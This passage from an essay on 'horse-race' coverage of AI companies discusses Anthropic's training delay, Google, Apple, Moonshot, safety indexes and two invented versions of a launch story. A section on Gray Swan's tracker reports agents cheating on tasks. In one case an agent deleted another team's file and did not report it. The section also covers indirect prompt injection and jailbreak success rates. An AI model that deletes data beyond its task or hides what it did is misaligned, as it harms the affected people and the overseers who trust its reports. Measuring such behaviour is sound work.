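Critics also worry that horse-race coverage makes recruits less interested in a company that slows down. Amodei describes the opposite effect. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, publicity about caution can help a company recruit and spread its practices to competitors.

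This account comes from an interested party and gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suggests that some recruits may praise the practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of the practice's importance. He also argues that any pressure Anthropic puts on competitors to be careful comes with pressure to speed up, because Anthropic is trying to stay at the front.

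### How much time rivals gain

A competitor that keeps to its own schedule gains at least six weeks on Anthropic at the start of training. A reporter who writes this is stating a fact, and leaving it out would make the story less informative. It is different from a source's claim about the cost and from a reporter's choice to build the story around the loss. Three invented sentences show the difference:

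- **Fact:** Rivals that keep to their schedules will gain at least six weeks on Anthropic's next training run.
- **Source's claim:** Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company in a close race.
- **Reporter's framing:** Anthropic has blinked, handing OpenAI the chance it was waiting for.

Amodei had a reason to emphasise the cost, because a costly precaution looks more sincere. The third sentence would need evidence that OpenAI could use the time and that the delay was due to timidity.

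The codebook proposed earlier does not separate these well. Its item on delay covers any story that presents a delay as a loss of "position, customers or time", but every delay loses time. The item should require a loss of position or customers, and coders should record whether the reporter or a source describes the loss.

A six-week delay at the start of training may also make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the effect is small because Anthropic's research and development would continue during the delay, and says that the forecasting model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

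The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. If the company kept this up while AI research became increasingly automated, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Most of the headlines in the table led with the six-week delay, but Reuters led with the waiting period, which it called a "speed limit" and which the forecasters consider more important.

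These estimates weaken stories of great sacrifice or great safety gains, but they measure only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make the model weights much harder to steal, the risk falls even though the forecast date hardly changes. Customers will also wait six weeks longer if the next model is delayed by that much, whatever happens to the forecast.

Some critics thought Anthropic had slowed down far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier likened Amodei's call for a slowdown to braking to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Coverage that treated the delay only as a setback for Anthropic would have left out this objection.

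### Google before Bard

Google's late entry into chatbots is a better example of caution reported as falling behind. The company showed a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company must be more conservative than a small startup because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

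In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In March 2023, The Wall Street Journal published a story headlined "How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening". The headline fits the pattern critics describe, in which one company's caution gives a competitor an advantage. It was also largely true, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and added OpenAI's technology to Bing while Google was still preparing its chatbot, Bard.

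Caution was probably only part of the reason for Google's delay. Advertising brought in about 80 percent of its revenue, much of it from search, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives users fewer chances to click on ads. The risk Dean described was also partly a risk to Google. From outside, a company protecting its reputation and main business may look the same as one protecting the public, and a reporter who attributes the whole delay to caution could overstate how much caution held Google back.

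Hurrying also caused problems. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and two days later its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed an error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional answer. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees thought Google had neglected ethics in its rush to catch up, and that one tester had called Bard "a pathological liar". Reporters who had covered the competition therefore also covered its effect on safety, though Bard was already public by then.

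None of this shows that press coverage caused Google to hurry. Its managers could see for themselves how quickly people were adopting ChatGPT.

### Apple's late start

Apple's best-known AI delay was mainly a failure to finish a product, although the Wall Street Journal's headline about Apple falling behind, which Roth and Voitl criticised, seems to describe a case like the previous one. In June 2024 Apple showed a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use personal information and act across apps. It advertised these features with its new phones, then postponed them in March 2025. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the first version had not reached the quality customers needed.

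The coverage of Apple's delay is weak evidence that reporters punish restraint. It was fair to describe Apple as behind, because it couldn't yet deliver features it had advertised, and a company that had chosen to go slowly probably wouldn't have advertised them first. Apple did show some caution in refusing to ship unreliable software, since an assistant that acts on someone's messages can do harm when it makes mistakes.

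Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained that one of them had attributed a false story to the BBC. The broadcaster called the summaries "error-strewn" and reported the suspension as a response to a fault. The benefit of stopping was visible because the feature had already harmed a named victim, whereas it is seldom visible when a company delays a product before anyone has used it.

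### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower score

A safety measure can also lower a company's score without delaying a release. Before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement.

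A table that showed only the final score would make Kimi look less capable than a competitor at 90 percent, without showing that Moonshot had lowered the score on purpose. A study of how far models with public weights lag in cybersecurity would likewise count the missing 9.5 points as part of the lag. Both would make a precaution look like falling behind, even if no reporter used racing language.

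The Next Web avoided this with the headline "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills". The headline presents the reduction as a choice, and "says" attributes the claim to the company. Readers still need the predecessor's score, because even with its hacking skills "cut", the new model was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Anyone who downloads the weights may also be able to train some of the skills back in.

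### When slowing down looks like a tactic

Some of the most hostile responses to talk of slowing down in 2026 treated it as a tactic for staying ahead. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They argued that competitive pressure discourages each company from slowing down alone. In September, Amodei called for slower growth in what AI models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Neither Amodei nor the employees asked for an immediate halt, and in his November essay Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

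David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied that companies were free to slow down without the government's help. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web that Sacks also wanted them to stop asking for anything in return. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) presented Sacks's response as exposing the companies.

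Writers who wanted regulation also had doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

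These are mostly opinion pieces, so they cannot show how ordinary news stories covered the idea. But they suggest that the critics' charge is too narrow. A story that explains a slowdown by what the leading company would gain uses the strategy frame, and it can discredit caution as effectively as a story that calls the slowdown a loss. A company that slows down could then be distrusted if it is ahead or described as beaten if it is behind.

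The suspicion can still be justified. In November, Sacks called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. Mandatory testing could have that effect, and Anthropic is one of the companies best able to pay for it.

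Other parts of the proposal fit the charge less well. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain mostly free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted convenient regulation would more likely ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. The charge could still be true, because strict laws can also burden smaller competitors more. But it is about the legislation, so the training delay would be real even if the charge were true.

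Sacks argued in September that a company can slow down without permission, and Anthropic's delay showed that it can. But the employees had written only that competition discourages slowing down, and a delay equivalent to two or three days of capability growth is too small to show that a company could stay competitive through a long one.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the "delay" would be its normal schedule. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators may offer a better check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have access similar to an employee's. If their access extends to training plans, reporters could ask them whether the company had really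 scheduled the run for November and what it used its computers for instead.

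## What journalists say, and the alternatives they propose

Many critics of AI coverage work in newsrooms or study them, and they mostly blame reporters' working conditions. Their explanations fit horse-race stories well, although few of the critics were discussing those stories specifically.

### Speed, swarming and company claims

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, describes newsrooms that cannot keep up with AI releases in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. Being even a day late can ruin a story, so reporters cover the launch and move on before anyone knows whether the product worked or people adopted it. "What is missing is follow-up reporting," Porto says. Rankings suit these conditions because the company has usually published a benchmark table by launch day, when nobody can yet know whether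 a coding model will save its buyers money over the next six months.

Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for The Atlantic, adds that reporters follow one another, which he calls a "swarming effect". When a subject fills their social media feeds, they feel as if the whole world is discussing it, and they all write about it. This is a better explanation for why launch stories resemble each other than for why they would focus on who is ahead. The launch stories about Fable and Mythos 5.2 all covered the same event, and most led with what the models could do.

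Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news, has noticed that reporters often accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. A reporter who repeats a company's claim that its model leads on six benchmarks has written a horse-race story without deciding to. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a 2018 study that partly supports Simon's observation, in which nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. The figure is old, and it doesn't show how many of those announcements reporters checked. Nielsen also cites Canadian researchers who found that the press covered AI more as business news than as science. That finding may be more relevant to horse-race coverage, because business reporters routinely compare companies.

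In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published six months after the chatbot's launch, Paris Martineau, then a reporter at The Information, blamed financial pressure for the coverage and said, "It is systemic." Advertising revenue had collapsed, newsrooms had shrunk, and publishers needed traffic from search engines.

These accounts explain why reporters depend on launches and on what companies tell them. The link between that dependence and ranking companies is an inference. Porto and Simon also study journalism, so only Warzel and Martineau were describing their own work.

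### Whether readers want the race

Editors may also publish contest stories because people choose to read them. The political scientists Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn tested for such demand in *Consumer Demand for Election News: The Horserace Sells* (2004). In the weeks before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave voters access to a wide variety of campaign reports and recorded which ones they chose. Voters preferred reports on the horse race and strategy to those on the issues.

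Politically engaged people were especially drawn to the race. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, considered this particularly important because they follow political news most closely. It also fits Andrew Gelman's suggestion that people who read campaign news usually know whom they support, so they have less need to learn about the issues and more interest in whether their candidate will win. The AI counterpart might be someone who already owns Anthropic shares, whereas a hospital manager still deciding whether a chatbot should answer patients' questions needs different information.

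The experiment measured what people picked, which may not be what they value or learn from. The result could also depend on how well reporters had written the issue stories, and the researchers discussed how journalists could make such stories "more relevant and marketable". Audience demand also does not rule out other causes of horse-race coverage. The Monkey Cage notes that journalists enjoy writing about strategy because it lets them add their own interpretations.

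*Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka, 2014) compared the stories people selected in a laboratory with the kinds of news they said they wanted. Whatever kind they said they wanted, participants tended to select negative stories, and those more interested in politics had a greater preference for strategic ones. This may explain how contest stories can attract clicks even though, as Zoizner found, people rate them as less interesting. The conference version presents the work as partly an extension of the 2004 study beyond the United States and election campaigns. That makes it slightly more relevant to AI news, but the stories were still about politics. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with stories about AI companies.

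### The case for covering rivalry

A better defence of race coverage than its popularity is that competition affects what AI companies do, including on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some of the companies now make their commitments depend on what competitors do.

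Suppose a company promises strict safeguards unless a rival releases an equally capable model without them. The promise then depends on how the two models compare, so a reporter who refused to cover rank could not tell readers whether the safeguards still applied.

Investors and customers also need comparisons. An investor in one AI company wants to know whether its customers are leaving for another, and a business choosing between two coding agents needs to know which does the work better. If reporters covered each product separately, readers would have little to rely on besides each company's claims about its own product. Comparisons can also expose false or doubtful claims. Marie found the conflicting scores for Claude Opus 5 by comparing companies' tables.

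Rivalry is also a legitimate subject of accountability reporting. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told the Columbia Journalism Review that one neglected story was the "incredible consolidation of power and money" among the few people who had invested in generative AI and were building it. A reporter can hardly investigate that consolidation without asking which companies are gaining customers, researchers and computing power, and what they do with the advantage.

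All of this justifies reporting the facts of competition more than it justifies building a story around them. In the example of the conditional promise, a reporter who covered the rank but left out the safeguards would have missed why the rank mattered.

### Five recommendations for reporters

In October 2024 Roth and Voitl turned Rosen's rule about odds and stakes into advice for AI reporters. Their article for the Reynolds Journalism Institute makes five recommendations:

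1. Be careful about treating new developments as advances or progress.
2. Investigate how people use AI, whether it is safe, and how it affects work, the economy and the environment.
3. Cover the role of policymakers.
4. Expose bias in AI systems, for instance by examining the data used to train them.
5. Emphasise collaboration over competition.

The recommendations about progress and collaboration address the horse-race frame directly. A reporter who doubts that every new model is an advance will ask what a company is better at before writing that it has "pulled ahead." The recommendation about uses and safety addresses the frame partly. Roth and Voitl argue that stories about rival developers push aside questions about the public, but a reporter can add paragraphs on jobs to a story that is still about who is winning.

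Covering policymakers and exposing bias would improve almost any technology story. A report on one police force's use of facial recognition needs both, even though it involves no competition between companies. A reporter who investigates bias could still write that one company had beaten another on a bias test. Even Roth and Voitl's case for covering policymakers includes a quotation that presents legislators as losing a race, with AI "several generations ahead" by the time Congress can draft legislation.

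The advice to prefer stories about collaboration would also slant coverage. Reporters who look for collaboration will find plenty, because companies like to announce partnerships and joint pledges, but some of these mean little. In the Future of Life Institute's index, four companies with no safety framework of their own gained some credit for signing shared commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Companies can also collaborate against the public interest, such as by lobbying together for weaker rules. Roth and Voitl support the recommendation with a quotation from an official at the Digital Cooperation Organization, which exists to promote cooperation. It would be fairer to report either competition or collaboration when it changes what a company does.

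Other proposals concern reporters' habits. Porto wants reporters to ask who benefits from a product and what the tradeoffs are. Warzel wants them to focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. That would reduce guesses about who will lead next year, but a strict version would also discourage stories about the dangers of models that companies have not yet trained. Those dangers were the reason for Anthropic's delay in November. Martineau suggested that newsrooms add ground rules to their style guides, such as not describing chatbots as if they were people. A similar rule could require reporters to check that a lead exceeds the margin of error before calling anyone the leader.

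### Ranking companies by safety

Another option is to keep comparing AI companies and their models, but score them on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026), whose index grades companies, hopes that visible, comparable grades will put pressure on their reputations and counteract the competitive incentive to choose profit over safety. On 1 December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models.

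The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including some that measure how well a model's safeguards withstand people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons and another that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that, for the cheating test, Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

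OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank near the top is uncertain, but it clearly cheated far less often than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A reporter could easily turn these results into a misleading ranking of companies. Anthropic's models do not always beat Google's, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Anthropic's older Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent. The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

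Low percentages can also mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for chemical misuse is 1.4 percent, which is the chance that one attempt gets past its safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.986⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once may fail every time. But Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

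Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers. They could still train on similar tasks, and models may recognise the tests. If a score counts only dangerous answers, a company could also improve it by blocking every chemistry question, including a student's. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, notes that most public data on model safety come from the developers, so the tracker still provides something scarce.

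The institute's index is broader and relies more on judgment. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides what matters most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages across the areas. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral was last with 0.33.

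Small differences in these averages look more important once they become letters or ranks. The index's table lists OpenAI at a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, although the text still lists it at a C+. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 on the institute's scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud on a difference of 0.01. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. It also added two indicators and a reviewer after the previous edition, which could account for some of the changes.

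One of the indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until it is safe. If the reviewers weighted all ten indicators in that area equally, each would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, so a company could gain little directly from either. But survey answers also supply evidence for other indicators. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, though, and reviewers had other reasons for marking xAI down, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of minors.

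A company could also improve its grade by publishing a good policy and then not following it. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

Letter grades have one advantage over a leaderboard. The reviewers use absolute standards, so every company can do badly, and eWeek's headline is about the low top grade rather than the winner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the same report for a story about broken commitments. But safety scores do not remove contest language. The index itself describes Mistral as "dead last", and Faisal writes that OpenAI and Anthropic "sweep the top seven". The headline of *A model that cheats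 on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) combines the two approaches, opening with a quotation about why cheating matters and then comparing the companies.

It is unclear whether pressure on companies' reputations works. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest index, but no company scored above a C+ in either of the last two editions. While the institute was grading them, the leading companies also weakened their promises to pause, though they might have weakened them further without the grades.

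### The same launch, told twice

A reporter doesn't need a new ranking to improve a launch story. Here is an invented example in which Pellworth finally releases the model it had postponed in December. The first version is a conventional contest story:

> Pellworth snatched back the coding crown on Tuesday with the launch of Beacon 2, three months after Norvane's Tern 3 knocked it off the top spot. The new model solved 54 percent of the problems on a closely watched coding test, edging out Tern 3's 52 percent. It was a badly needed win for Pellworth, which has been losing customers to its fiercest rival since it shelved the model in December. Pellworth is also attacking on price, undercutting Tern 3 by a fifth. But its time at the top could be short, as Norvane is preparing to strike back with Tern 4 within weeks.

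The second has the same number of words, 106:

> Pellworth launched Beacon 2 on Tuesday, priced a fifth below Norvane's Tern 3. Beacon 2 solved 54 percent of 500 coding problems and Tern 3 solved 52 percent, a difference too small to show which is better. Pellworth had held Beacon 2 back since December and lost customers to Norvane as a result. It delayed the launch because the model helped testers write working malware in 31 of 200 attempts. After retraining, the model did so in 4. No outsider has repeated the tests. Hospitals that use Pellworth's records software will switch to the model on 1 April. Norvane plans to launch Tern 4 within weeks. Our reporters will check on 1 July whether Beacon 2's safeguards have held.

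The second version keeps the prices, the scores, the lost customers and Norvane's plans. It makes room for the other facts by dropping phrases such as "going on the attack" and "a badly needed win". Pellworth still loses customers because of the delay, but readers now learn what the company found and what changed during it. They also learn that the model still sometimes helps people write malware, so the version is not simply more favorable to a cautious company.

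The second version would take longer to report. A reporter could write the first from a press release and a benchmark table, but the second requires reading the safety tests and finding out whether anyone outside the company has repeated them and which customers will get the model. The July date partly answers Porto's complaint, because it gives editors an event to plan for when no company has announced one. But the newsroom still has to follow up in July, when it will have other launches to cover.

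Nobody appears to have tested a rewrite like this on readers of AI news, and Roth and Voitl report no test of their recommendations. In the political experiments, Adriaansen's results on mixed stories give some support for keeping the competitive facts, while those of Westwood and colleagues suggest that readers may ignore a margin of error. Telling readers in words that two scores are "too close to show which is better" might work better than a margin, but that is a guess.

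Researchers could randomly assign readers to the two versions and ask them a week later what the tests found and which model was better at coding. The right answer to the second question would be "Neither is clearly better." Because the versions differ in several ways, a good result would support the rewrite as a whole but wouldn't show which change helped. Finding that out would require versions that add only the uncertainty, only the safety findings, or only the hospitals.
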